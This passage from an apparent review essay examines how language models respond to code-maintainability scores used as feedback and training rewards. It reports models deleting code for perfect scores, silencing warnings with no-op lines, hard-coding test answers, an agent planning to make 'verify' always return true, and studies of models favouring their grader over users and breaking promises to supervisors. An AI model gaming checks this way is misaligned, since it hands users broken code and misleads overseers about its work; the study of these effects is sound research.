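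Anyone who still wants to compare models by maintainability score should include only tasks that all of them solved and report average code length next to the score. Any human code in the comparison should serve the same purpose as the models' code, because comparing against forum answers gives the opposite result from comparing against operating system functions. If one model still leads by a few points, someone has to read both versions to find out what the extra lines in the longer one are for.

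## What models do when they are shown the score and told to improve it

Models that write short functions get extra points even when they aren't told to improve their score. Many coding tools now also show the model its score. After the model writes some code, an analyser measures it, and a program sends the model the analyser's report with an instruction to fix the problems it lists. The model revises the code and the analyser measures it again. This repeats until the report lists no problems, the model stops revising, or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

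The short version of `read_price` never uses its `default` parameter, so the analyser reports an unused parameter. The model can respond in at least three ways. It can catch the file error and return the default price, which is presumably what the parameter was for. It can delete the parameter, which breaks any code that passes one. Or it can add the line `_ = default`, which assigns the value to a throwaway name and does nothing with it. Each response removes the warning, so the loop ends equally soon whichever one the model picks.

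### An empty file with a perfect score

The simplest way to get a clean report is to delete the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, describes a case from a 2026 paper on research software by Islam, Soveizi and colleagues. They used a feedback loop with local models, hosted on the user's own computers. In some later rounds the models deleted the code, and the practically empty output got an MI of 100 and had no code smells. Islam and colleagues discarded those rounds.

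The maintainability index rises as code gets shorter. Its formula uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a tool has to pick some value for an empty file, and the top of the scale is the obvious choice. A score based on rule violations has the same weakness, because a file with no code can't break a rule.

It isn't clear that the models deleted the code because doing so raised the score. A small model may also return an empty answer because it handles long files poorly. Either way, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would keep the empty file.

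The usual safeguard is to run tests and discard any revision that fails. Blyth and colleagues (2025), whose loop Kadam describes, gave the worst possible rating to any revision that failed a test. Over ten rounds, the share of GPT-4o's programs with a security warning fell from 45% to 13%, and the share that passed the tests rose from 37% to 47%.

A test gate stops empty files but catches only what the tests check, and a static analyser gate can miss even more. Kadam cites an experiment by Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) in which models revised programs over many rounds. Adding a static analyser as a gate increased the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%, because models had removed defensive checks and no analyser rule reports a missing check.

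### The same programs with and without feedback

Hagatulah and colleagues ran the largest experiment on a maintainability score, testing CodeHealth on 24,620 solutions to programming contest problems. Their agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that fits on a single large graphics processor. Starting from the same original each time, the agent refactored every program twice, trying to improve its structure without changing what it does.

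In one run the agent had to find the problems itself, and in the other it could call CodeHealth, which returned the score and listed each code smell with its location and severity. Its instructions were to revise the program, call CodeHealth again and repeat if problems remained, but the agent decided when to stop. The table shows the share of programs whose score rose, the share that passed all their tests, and the share that did both.

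| Language | Programs | Score rose, without / with feedback | Passed tests, without / with | Both, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 9,825 | 30.6% / 69.6% | 62.1% / 59.8% | 17.6% / 42.8% |
| Java | 9,795 | 46.9% / 81.8% | 77.2% / 68.6% | 33.6% / 54.8% |
| Python | 5,000 | 43.0% / 77.2% | 82.4% / 78.7% | 34.4% / 60.3% |

Feedback raised the share of improved scores by 34 to 39 percentage points and lowered the share of passing programs by 2.3 to 8.6 points. With feedback, the average final score was about half a point higher in C++ and Java and 0.4 points higher in Python.

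The C++ figures exaggerate the damage to the programs. In 575 of the failed C++ runs with feedback, the software that connects the agent to CodeHealth crashed before the agent had finished a revision. Of the remaining runs, 63.5% passed, slightly more than without feedback, though the crashes mostly affected longer programs, so the remaining ones may have been easier. In Java, crashes account for less than one of the 8.6 points.

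In all three languages, more of the failing programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. In Java, such programs rose from 12.6% to 19.1% of all programs. These are the failures a developer is most likely to miss, because the program compiles and seems to work.

Feedback also changed the kinds of edits the agent made. In Java, variable renames fell from 41% to 16% of edits, while edits that moved part of a method into a new method rose from 6% to 45%. The number of new methods rose from about 11,000 to 35,000, or more than three per program. Python changed in the same direction, with new methods rising from 5% to 24% of edits. These counts come from RefactoringMiner, which compares the structure of two versions of a program without using CodeHealth and doesn't support C++.

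The renaming seems more useful than Hagatulah and colleagues suggest, who regard it as cosmetic and warn that it can create an illusion of maintenance. Contest programs often have one-letter names, and replacing x with "price" may help a maintainer more than splitting a function does. The agent renamed far fewer variables once it had the score. This fits the multitask argument, but it was also partly because the agent was instructed to change only what the reported problems required. Nobody measured whether the renames it no longer made would have been good ones.

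### Real restructuring, or problems moved elsewhere

The agent removed most of the smells that come from long, tangled functions. With feedback, overlong methods fell by 96% in Java, 90% in C++ and 73% in Python, and complicated conditions fell by 52% to 61%. But in Java, functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825.

The two changes are connected. A contest program often does its whole calculation in one function, where every line can use every variable. If the agent moves ten of those lines into a new function, it has to pass in each variable they need:

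```
update_best(row, col, grid, seen, queue, best, limit)
```

A maintainer now has to keep these seven values in the same order in the new function and in every call to it. In Java, cases of "primitive obsession", where code passes around bare numbers and strings instead of small named types, also rose from 2,274 to 6,078. The agent also created too many arguments without feedback, but less often. The Java count then rose to about 2,800, so feedback strengthened a tendency the agent already had.

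Hagatulah and colleagues give three reasons to believe the improvement is real. Earlier studies linked CodeHealth to defects and development time, RefactoringMiner independently confirmed the structural edits, and the list of individual smells includes the new problems. They also acknowledge that part of the gain comes from judging the agent by CodeHealth, the same score that guided it. Borg's employer sells CodeHealth.

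The first two reasons are weaker than they look. By Goodhart's law, the link found in the earlier studies may not hold for code that an agent has revised to improve its score. RefactoringMiner can confirm that the agent created a new method, but it also counts a method made by splitting a calculation at an arbitrary point.

The extra arguments are better evidence about what happened. CodeHealth reports that smell, so the agent could see it after each revision. The instructions also told it to go back if new problems appeared. The agent still left thousands of cases, and most scores rose because the smells it removed weighed more in the score than the ones it added. A maintainer might well accept this trade, since a 150-line function with deeply nested loops is usually harder to change than five well-named functions that each take six arguments. The smaller functions lose that advantage if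 the agent split the code at arbitrary points.

The agent probably improved the structure of many of these programs, but the rise in the score overstates the improvement by an unknown amount.

The agent's reasoning gives a little evidence against deliberate gaming. Hagatulah and colleagues read the logs of seven sessions. In one, the program already scored 9.68 out of 10, and the agent stopped after several failed rewrites because it concluded that the last smell was inherent in the problem. In another, it gave up after three attempts to simplify a search function that naturally had two parts. The agent could have cleared the report by adding a directive telling CodeScene to ignore the smell, but both times it left the smell in place. Two sessions are too few to show how common this is.

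Without a score, a model has no such clear stopping point. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a model repeatedly refactored code that was already well structured. The first rounds removed comments and renamed things, and later rounds changed very little, but the model never left the code entirely alone. A score can limit this pointless editing, although it can also prolong it if the last smell can't sensibly be removed.

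### Feedback works worst on the worst code

Feedback made the agent more likely to succeed when the program's starting score was high and less likely when it was low. Hagatulah and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the score rose and the program still passed its tests. They estimated that feedback switched from lowering the chance of success to raising it at a starting score of 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python.

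| Starting CodeHealth | C++ | Java and Python |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Success rate 34 points higher with feedback | 26 points or more higher |
| 5 | 1 point higher | 8 points lower in Java, 25 lower in Python |

Below the break-even point, the agent usually still raised the score, but it broke the program more often, probably because it is hard to tell which lines of tangled code depend on each other and therefore where to cut. The revisions that did work had larger CodeHealth gains. Among C++ programs below the break-even point that still passed their tests, the median gain was 3.3 points with feedback and 1.25 without.

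These thresholds are rough, and they don't show that Python code has to be healthier than C++ code before an agent can safely work on it. Only 10 of the 5,000 Python programs started below 6, and the estimate for a starting score of 5 is based on six programs. The connection to CodeHealth also crashed in 13% of the C++ runs that started below 7 and in only 3% of the others, which makes feedback look worse on poor C++ code than it was.

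CodeScene also uses the same default thresholds for all three languages, so a method counts as too long at 70 lines in both C++ and Python. As with the MI, a C++ program that scores 6 may therefore be less tangled than a Python program with the same score.

The agent most often broke something in the worst files, which are the ones a company would most like help with. Part of the problem is that the experimenters withheld the tests to imitate a project with poor test coverage. The agent could have written its own checks, but it tried to run the revised program in only one of the seven sessions. An agent that routinely compiled and tested its work would have caught many of the failures.

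### The same number of attempts without the report

With feedback, the agent also took about ten turns per program instead of five and used three to five times as many tokens. With the resources used for one Java run with feedback, it could have made about five separate attempts without feedback and kept the best. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra work rather than the content of CodeHealth's feedback.

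Kadam tested this kind of alternative by giving each technique the same number of model calls. In the analyser loop, the model wrote a program and then received up to three findings per round from the Python analysers Pylint, Bandit and Safety. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the tests given in the task and had fewer findings. The alternative, best-of-n sampling, drew n answers and kept the one that a scorer ranked highest. The scorer used the same analysers and tests, but the model never saw their reports.

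The table compares the results of four calls with those of a single attempt. SonarQube counted the maintainability issues, partly from the same analysers' reports. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the code's readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, with a correction for length.

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines: one attempt / loop / best of four | Judge's rating: one attempt / loop / best of four |
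|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 / 7.8 / 15.3 | 4.30 / 4.53 / 4.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 / 11.3 / 21.8 | 3.55 / 3.75 / 3.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 / 10.2 / 19.2 | 3.74 / 3.94 / 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 / 10.8 / 20.7 | 3.96 / 3.84 / 4.27 |

The loop does far better than best-of-four sampling on the analysers' count, but worse on the judge's rating for every model. Its rating is still higher than a single attempt's for three of the four models, so the feedback helped somewhat, but drawing four answers and picking one improved the code more for the same number of calls.

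The loop has no clear advantage on other measures either. On cognitive complexity, a count of branches that gives extra weight to nested ones, the loop did better than best-of-four for one model and worse for another. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the loop's code lower for three of the four models. People rated the loop's code 0.14 points lower on the same five-point scale. That difference is within the margin of error, even though one method's code had about half as many issues per 1,000 lines as the other's.

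Kadam rated 440 programs by hand, and those with fewer issues generally looked more maintainable (the correlation between rating and issue count was −0.81). But when the loop directly reduced the issue count, the ratings did not rise, which is the pattern Goodhart's law predicts. The human evidence is limited because the second rater worked at the same company as Kadam and most of the tasks were single Python functions.

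When the four models got a single call with an instruction to write good-quality code, but no report, the number of issues per 1,000 lines rose by 4 to 7 for each model. The judge's ratings hardly changed.

The loop may also have made some programs less correct. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 96.4% with one attempt and 90.2% with the loop, and the larger Gemma model fell from 96.1% to 86.1%, even though the loop rejected revisions that failed the visible tests. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, improved from 81.3% to 84.9%. On contest problems published after the models' training, however, Kadam found no clear change for any model. The models may have memorised HumanEval+ answers that the loop then changed, or a model that already passes 96% may have little room to change except by getting worse.

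Kadam also trained the two Gemma models to write code with fewer findings. One copy of each model learned from clean solutions, another from pairs in which one solution had fewer findings, and a third from a reward that required passing tests and no findings. The reward worked best. With four samples each, the trained models had 12.9 and 14.0 issues per 1,000 lines, compared with 19.2 and 20.7 for the untrained ones. But the judge's ratings changed by no more than 0.17 points under any method, and human ratings rose by less than 0.1. As with the loop, nearly all of the gain was in the measure being optimised.

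Most studies would have missed this, because only 70 of the 628 in the review measured any quality apart from the one they were meant to improve. Studies that use a second measure can find a much smaller effect. In a security study that Kadam cites, GPT-4's improvement was 32.7 points when measured with Bandit, the analyser that had guided it, but 10.2 points when measured with CodeQL, another analyser.

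The review also includes a broader test, on the larger Gemma model, of 66 published techniques for improving readability, speed or security. Only one clearly beat best-of-n sampling on the measure it was mainly meant to improve, and 22 were clearly worse. With 66 comparisons, about two would look clearly better by chance.

### Clean reports and rejected fixes

Developers can reject a fix even when it passes the analyser's checks. In the CORE system, a model proposes ten revisions for a reported problem and further model calls rank them. According to Kadam, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks. Only one reviewer judged each revision, so it is hard to know how often a second would have agreed. Even if the reviewers were fairly strict, the result suggests that a clean report is a poor substitute for a review. In another system, CodeCureAgent, an extra approval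 step stopped 249 incorrect fixes that would otherwise have gone through.

In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) tested whether removing code smells improves code by other measures. They had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each revise the same 450 Java files from 15 open-source systems. For each file, the analyser PMD listed the smells, their system turned the list into a plan, the model rewrote the file, and PMD counted the smells again. The system did not send remaining smells back for another round.

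| | Before | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 3,021 | 959 | 822 | 952 |
| Average MI per file | 75.6 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 4,631 | 4,606 | 3,654 | 4,301 |
| Total lines of code | 91,574 | 89,673 | 77,151 | 88,562 |

The number of code smells fell by about 70% for every model, but the average maintainability index hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the edits were useless, because the index mostly measures function length and a small fix can remove a smell without shortening anything. Cyclomatic complexity is more informative here, and it fell clearly only for Gemini, which also deleted the most code, about 16% of all lines.

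The list of smells made the edits more focused. On 150 of the files, Waseem and colleagues compared their system with a plain instruction to reduce the smells. In the median file, the system removed all the smells, while the plain instruction removed 21%. Its median edit changed 14 lines, compared with 65 for the plain instruction. Hagatulah and colleagues also found that their agent changed fewer lines with feedback than without. A specific report seems to reduce unnecessary rewriting, which makes a revision easier to review.

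One alarming figure in the same study is probably a measurement error. The study reports that only 57% of the revised files kept their critical "assert" and "fail" calls, which stop a program or test when something is wrong. The count is exactly 257 of 450 files for each of the three models, although they edited the code in very different ways. The counts would be unlikely to match if the models had deleted the calls independently, but they would match if the check's result depended on something in the original files.

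The removal of public methods, which code in other files can call, is a more convincing problem. This happened in 71 of Gemini's revised files, 41 of GPT-5.5's and 34 of Opus 4.8's. The models saw one file at a time, so they could not check whether other files used a method before deleting it. The revised file then had fewer smells, but the error appeared in another file, which was not measured.

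## What happens when a code-quality score becomes a training reward

A feedback loop improves one program at a time and leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also use a quality score to train the model, so it writes higher-scoring code without seeing a report. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards for its own attempts.

In each round of training, the model gets a task and writes several programs for it. Software called the reward function scores each program. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to write more programs like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones. The model gets no explanation of the scores, so it learns whatever habits go with high ones.

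### Why the best answer can be no code

GRPO, a popular training algorithm, compares a model's attempts at the same task. It subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 if an analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise. The model writes three programs with one warning each and returns one empty file. The average reward is 0.25, so the empty file gets +1.7 and each program gets −0.6. Training then makes empty files more likely, even if all three programs solved the task.

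With this reward, an empty file scores the same as a clean program that works, so a model that can already write clean programs gains nothing by deleting them. The MI would be a worse reward because, however clean the code is, the model can raise its score by writing less, until it reaches an empty file, which a tool may score at 100.

In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for quality alone on a security dataset. The model learned to produce empty code or comments.

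### Type checking as a reward

Their solution, a training method called REAL, adds a reward for passing tests:

```
reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function
```

Quality is 1 if REAL's detectors find no problem and 0 otherwise. Function is the share of tests that the program passes. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Yao and colleagues say the two parts are averaged, which would make α 0.5. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

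For security tasks, the detectors check whether a user's input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without being made safe. For maintainability, REAL uses MyPy, which checks types in Python, meaning the kinds of value that code handles. A programmer can declare them like this:

```
def capped_sum(a: int, b: int) -> int:
```

MyPy reports missing type declarations and type errors, such as dividing text by a number. The declarations help a maintainer see what a function accepts, but type checking is a narrow test of maintainability because a 300-line function with obscure names can pass it.

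Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 2,038 Python problems. The table shows their results on 519 other problems.

| Model | Reward | Passed tests | Passed MyPy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
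| | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3 billion | No training | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| | Tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| | Quality only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
| | Both | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion | No training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training on the quality score alone ruined the smallest model but lowered the largest model's test score by only 2.5 points. Adding type declarations earned the full reward, and the larger models could probably add them to working programs. The smallest model rarely wrote a working program, so it gave up less by writing something trivial.

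There was no trade-off between the two goals under the mixed reward. The smallest model passed more tests with it than with a reward for tests alone, perhaps because fixing type errors also fixes some bugs. Rewarding only tests can greatly worsen other qualities of the code. On a set of database tasks, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers that passed the security check fell from 88% to 6% under that reward.

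The MyPy results overstate what we know about maintainability because the same detector provided the reward and measured the outcome. Much of the gain may also come from declaring types. Training the largest model only on example solutions raised its MyPy pass rate to 87%. A model can also declare every value as `Any`, which makes MyPy accept any use of the value but gives a maintainer no information about it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) includes this kind of gaming in its list of exploits. We can't tell from the pass rates whether REAL's models did this.

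### A mixed reward that people agreed with

Adding a test term to the reward doesn't guarantee that working code earns more than no code. With α at 0.5, an empty file would get 0.5 unless it counted as code that doesn't run. A program that passes every test but lacks one type declaration would also get 0.5, and a program with the same flaw that passes half the tests would get 0.25.

In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) used a riskier balance, with weights of 0.5 for quality, 0.3 for tests and 0.2 for correct formatting. Their quality score is 1/(1 + W), where W is the sum of the analysers' findings, counting 1 for a minor problem, 2.5 for a medium one and up to 10 for a critical one. A correctly formatted program that passes every test but has one medium problem gets 0.64. An empty code block would get 0.70 if the formatting check accepted it and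 the analysers found nothing.

Their models did not collapse. When the quality reward was added to training, the share of tests passed rose from 57% to 69% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and stayed at about 60% for a Llama model of the same size. For OLMo, which has 1 billion parameters, it fell from 31% to 22% while the quality score rose. Yao and colleagues found the same weakness in small models, but in a more severe form.

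Robeyns and Aitchison also used a held-out measure: they asked people to pick the higher-quality solution from pairs written by the two versions of the Qwen model, without saying which was which. People chose the version trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. In one example, that version dropped an unused import and an error handler that could never run, and declared its types. It also added a check for an empty list, which was redundant because the rest of the function already returned 0 in that case.

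This is the best evidence that a quality reward can improve code in ways people notice. The reward covered much more than the MI does, including unused code, missing documentation and security problems as well as cyclomatic complexity. But the raters did not have to change the code, and tidy code with declared types may look more maintainable than it is.

Differences in measurement and model size could explain why this result differs from the tiny gains in human ratings that Kadam found after training the Gemma models. A small but consistent improvement can win most paired comparisons and still hardly change an average rating on a five-point scale. Kadam's models were also much larger and probably had fewer obvious faults to remove.

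### Rewards that change the length of code

Rewarding a model for a better analyser score can lead it to write less code, even if it stops short of an empty file. Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) tested this in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning from Verification Feedback*, using two models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. When the reward only penalised problems found by Ruff, a Python analyser, training could push the models towards shorter answers, which had fewer Ruff errors but did not reliably solve more tasks. Adding tests to the reward reduced this problem, and the combined reward raised the share of tasks solved by up to 13 percentage points.

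A penalty for each problem favours short code, but Pylint's score can favour longer code because it divides the problems by the number of statements. A program with 20 statements and two warnings scores 9.0 out of 10, and adding 20 useless statements that break no rule raises the score to 9.5. A model trained on this score could therefore learn to pad its code, just as a developer can pad code to improve SonarQube's debt ratio.

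Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used Pylint's score as one of five rewards in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. The other four rewards checked whether the answer contained code and whether that code had valid syntax, resembled a known solution and passed tests. The researchers trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hard Python problems.

Training with the Pylint reward, which was calculated without running the code, did not make the models useless. Of HumanEval's 164 tasks, three models solved one, four and six more than before training, and the fourth solved five fewer. Differences this small could be due to chance. The models may have avoided collapse because answers without code received no reward and because they were large enough to write reasonable programs from the start. Ouyang and colleagues measured only whether programs passed tests,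 so it is unknown whether the Pylint reward made the code easier to maintain or just padded it.

The reward for valid syntax was much easier to satisfy, and it did more harm. DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole answer in steps instead of writing it from left to right, fell from solving 65% of HumanEval tasks to solving 49%. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to exploit the reward, since a program can have valid syntax and do nothing useful.

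Adding the test reward to the one for containing code was not enough for DiffuCoder either, which solved only 48% of the tasks. It solved 65% when training introduced the rewards for code, syntax, Pylint and tests one after another, adding each new one only after the model achieved good results. For this model, the order of the rewards mattered as well as whether they included tests.

### What the tests miss

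A test term helps because an empty file fails nearly every test. It helps less when a model can pass the tests without solving the problem. Suppose the tests for `capped_sum` check only that 7 and 8 give 10 and that 2 and 3 give 5. This function passes both:

```
def capped_sum(a: int, b: int) -> int:
    return {(7, 8): 10, (2, 3): 5}[(a, b)]
```

The function looks up the two expected answers in a table and crashes on any other numbers. MyPy reports no errors, and the function has one line of logic and no branches. Under REAL's formula, it earns the full reward, as does `return min(a + b, 10)`. A maintainer asked to raise the cap to 12 would have to rewrite the function, because it contains neither the cap nor the addition.

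Models can special-case the tests only if they know or can guess them, so developers usually keep most tests hidden. Testing the trained model on new problems also helps, because memorised answers fail there. REAL's higher pass rates on new problems suggest that its models did not mainly learn to special-case. More capable models may find other ways around the tests. Kadam cites an advanced model's training run in which an agent planned to make a function called "verify" always return true.

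Valid tests can also carry too little weight in the reward to prevent gaming. Suppose a team replaces MyPy in REAL's formula with the MI, scaled from 0 to 1, and sets α to 0.5. Deleting the error handling from the 40-line function adds 5 points of MI, which raises the reward by 0.025. If one of 40 tests checks what happens when a file is missing, failing it lowers the reward by only 0.0125. The model therefore gets a higher reward for deleting the error handling, even though a test covers it.

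The team could give no reward unless every test passes. That would protect the error handling in this example, but not any check that the tests leave out. It would also make hard tasks useless for training, because if all the attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Adding more tests also wouldn't reward the model for choosing the names "total" and "price" over "x" and "a".

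### Changing the MI through training examples

The MI of a model's code can also change a lot when training doesn't reward it. For *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on example solutions prepared in several ways, then measured the code the models wrote. The table shows the averages for APPS, a set of Python contest problems. The smell score follows Pylint's formula, and higher is better.

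| Training examples | Problems solved | MI | Smell score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.8% | 58.4 | 5.43 |
| The 20% most consistent in style | 9.5% | 63.3 | 5.44 |
| Faulty examples removed | 9.7% | 61.1 | 5.66 |
| Automatically tidied | 10.0% | 58.6 | 5.66 |
| Varied copies added | 9.2% | 56.3 | 5.67 |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2% | 55.1 | 5.83 |

The models trained on examples that Gemini rewrote were the best solvers and had the best smell score, but they had the lowest MI. Kuang and colleagues attribute the lower MI to more complex code and see a trade-off between correctness and maintainability. Part of the difference may instead come from program length, because MI falls as programs get longer. If these models wrote programs a quarter longer, with a proportional increase in volume, their MI would be about 3 points lower, which is most of the gap between the first and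 last rows. The smell score does not penalize length in this way.

The MI figures also include programs that don't work, which are at least 85% of the answers in every row. Choosing training examples by the MI of the resulting code would make MI a target even if no reward function used it. A team that did this would pick the set selected for style and get a model that solves a third fewer problems than the one trained on Gemini's examples.

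### Training in more than one language

None of these five training studies used the MI as a reward. All five used Python, but *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a reward from an analyser for React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. It puts the largest penalties on the lines where the analyser found errors.

If a team used the MI as a reward in several languages, the effect would depend on whether the model could choose the language. If each task specified the language, C's longer syntax would matter little under GRPO, because the algorithm compares only attempts at the same task. If the model could choose, its Python attempts would tend to get higher rewards than its C attempts, and it could learn to answer in Python regardless of what the project needs.

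The five studies also don't show whether a habit that training rewards in one language carries over to others. To find out, researchers could reward a model for the MI of its Python code and compare its C and Java code before and after training. They would need to compute the score, count error checks and run thorough tests. A model that had learned to write less in every language might leave out the memory checks that C programs need but Python programs don't.

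## How models differ from developers in raising a score

Reinforcement learning has a model write many answers and makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored highest. A developer rarely writes more than two or three versions of the same function. More attempts can raise the score even if nobody trains the model on it, because a team can generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest.

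### How many attempts widen the gap between score and quality

In best-of-n sampling, the gain in quality depends on how closely the score follows quality among a model's answers to one task. Suppose we measure both in standard deviations from the model's average for that task, and call the correlation between them r. If both follow a bell curve, then:

```
quality = r × score + remainder
```

Suppose a team samples 16 answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, that score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The part of quality that the score doesn't detect, such as good names, averages zero at every score, so choosing by score alone doesn't raise it on average. Quality therefore rises by only r times as much as the score, where r is the correlation between the two. If r is 0.3, quality rises by 0.53 standard deviations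 on average.

The last two columns of the table show the results if one answer in a hundred is an empty file, which gets the top score but is five standard deviations worse than the average answer.

| Answers drawn | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Chance of an empty file | Gain in quality with empty files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 4% | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 15% | −0.29 |
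| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 63% | −2.9 |

When none of the attempts are empty files, making more attempts never lowers the average quality, but the score increasingly overstates the improvement. When some are empty, making four attempts raises the average quality, but making 16 lowers it. Requiring code to pass tests would exclude the empty files, but not code with a rare flaw that raises the score and passes the tests.

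The result can also be worse than the formula suggests, because r may be lower here. The correlation of 0.83 between the early MI and engineers' ratings came from whole systems, which differ far more than 16 answers to one task do. The shortest of those answers may be short because they leave something out. If r were −0.3, the highest-scoring of the 16 would be 0.53 standard deviations worse than an average answer.

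Nobody seems to have measured r for the MI in this way. In Kadam's experiment, r was probably positive for the scorer, which combined tests with analysers, because the judge rated the best of four answers above a single attempt.

The formula covers only selection among answers the model would have written anyway. A model that edits its code in response to a score can produce code it would almost never have written otherwise, and we can infer little about that code from r. Developers can do this too, but they try far fewer edits.

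### Who pays for a bad edit

A developer who splits a function at an arbitrary point may have to explain the split to a colleague tomorrow and untangle it next year. A model doesn't face these consequences. Its training reward usually depends on what tests and analysers find within minutes, and once deployed, it normally starts each task with no memory of the last one. Training can discourage edits that cause trouble later only if the reward accounts for that trouble.

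Models also have less reason to choose a quick edit over a proper split. The split takes a developer far longer, but a model can do either in minutes.

Training may still favour adding three trivial functions that nothing calls over splitting the 40-line function. Both edits raise the function's MI by about the same amount, but restructuring often breaks tests and adding uncalled functions almost never does. About 31% of the Java programs failed their tests after Hagatulah and colleagues' agent refactored them with feedback.

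Suppose a model is rewarded for raising the MI only if the tests pass. At that failure rate, restructuring would be rewarded about seven times in ten, and adding trivial functions nearly every time. Training would then make trivial functions more common, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Models that side with the grader

A model's aims are hard to infer from its code, because a model that writes clean code because users want it behaves just like one that does so because its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these motives by changing what models believed.

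Researchers generated thousands of fake articles, memos and style guides, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer loops. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

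Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was instead between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, the results changed comparatively little during training.

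In another test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completing tasks, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Two of the coding habits in these experiments would also affect the MI. A comprehension can replace three lines with one, which raises the score, while code that catches errors adds lines and lowers it. A model that puts its grader's preferences first, and believes the grader uses the MI, might therefore write more comprehensions and catch fewer errors whatever its users want. This is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues didn't give models any beliefs about maintainability scores.

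They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and the trend was stronger on some than on others. It may not hold for other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always have this effect, though Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce it.

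Motives are also harder to check in models than in developers. Bouwers and colleagues suggest listening to how developers explain their work. Højmark and colleagues report that, in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. A reviewer reading the transcripts would therefore have found no explanation for some of those actions.

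### What training in many languages might reinforce

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested the framework on different training pipelines and models.

The post *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model that leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An AI model can succeed at each training task by being good at that task or by working out what the grader rewards. Skill at one task helps mainly with similar tasks, but the habit of thinking about the grader may help with all of them. Each new kind of task can therefore strengthen that habit more than it strengthens any particular skill.

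The result depends on two assumptions: that thinking about the grader gives the model an advantage on average, and that this habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post describes some of the other assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is thinking about the grader.

Adding Java and C tasks to Python training makes the training more varied, which by this hypothesis makes reward-seeking more likely. The size of the increase probably depends on the scorer. If the MI scores all three languages, the model can do well in each by writing short functions, without reasoning about the grader. But if each language has its own analyser with hundreds of rules, no single trick raises the score in every language, so working out what each analyser checks becomes more useful.

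Good habits can carry over too. Giving each function one job helps maintainers in Python, Java and C, so if the rewards in all three languages favour it, training in all three should strengthen that habit. We don't know which effect would be larger, because nobody seems to have compared training on a maintainability reward in one language with training in several.

### How habits and cheats spread

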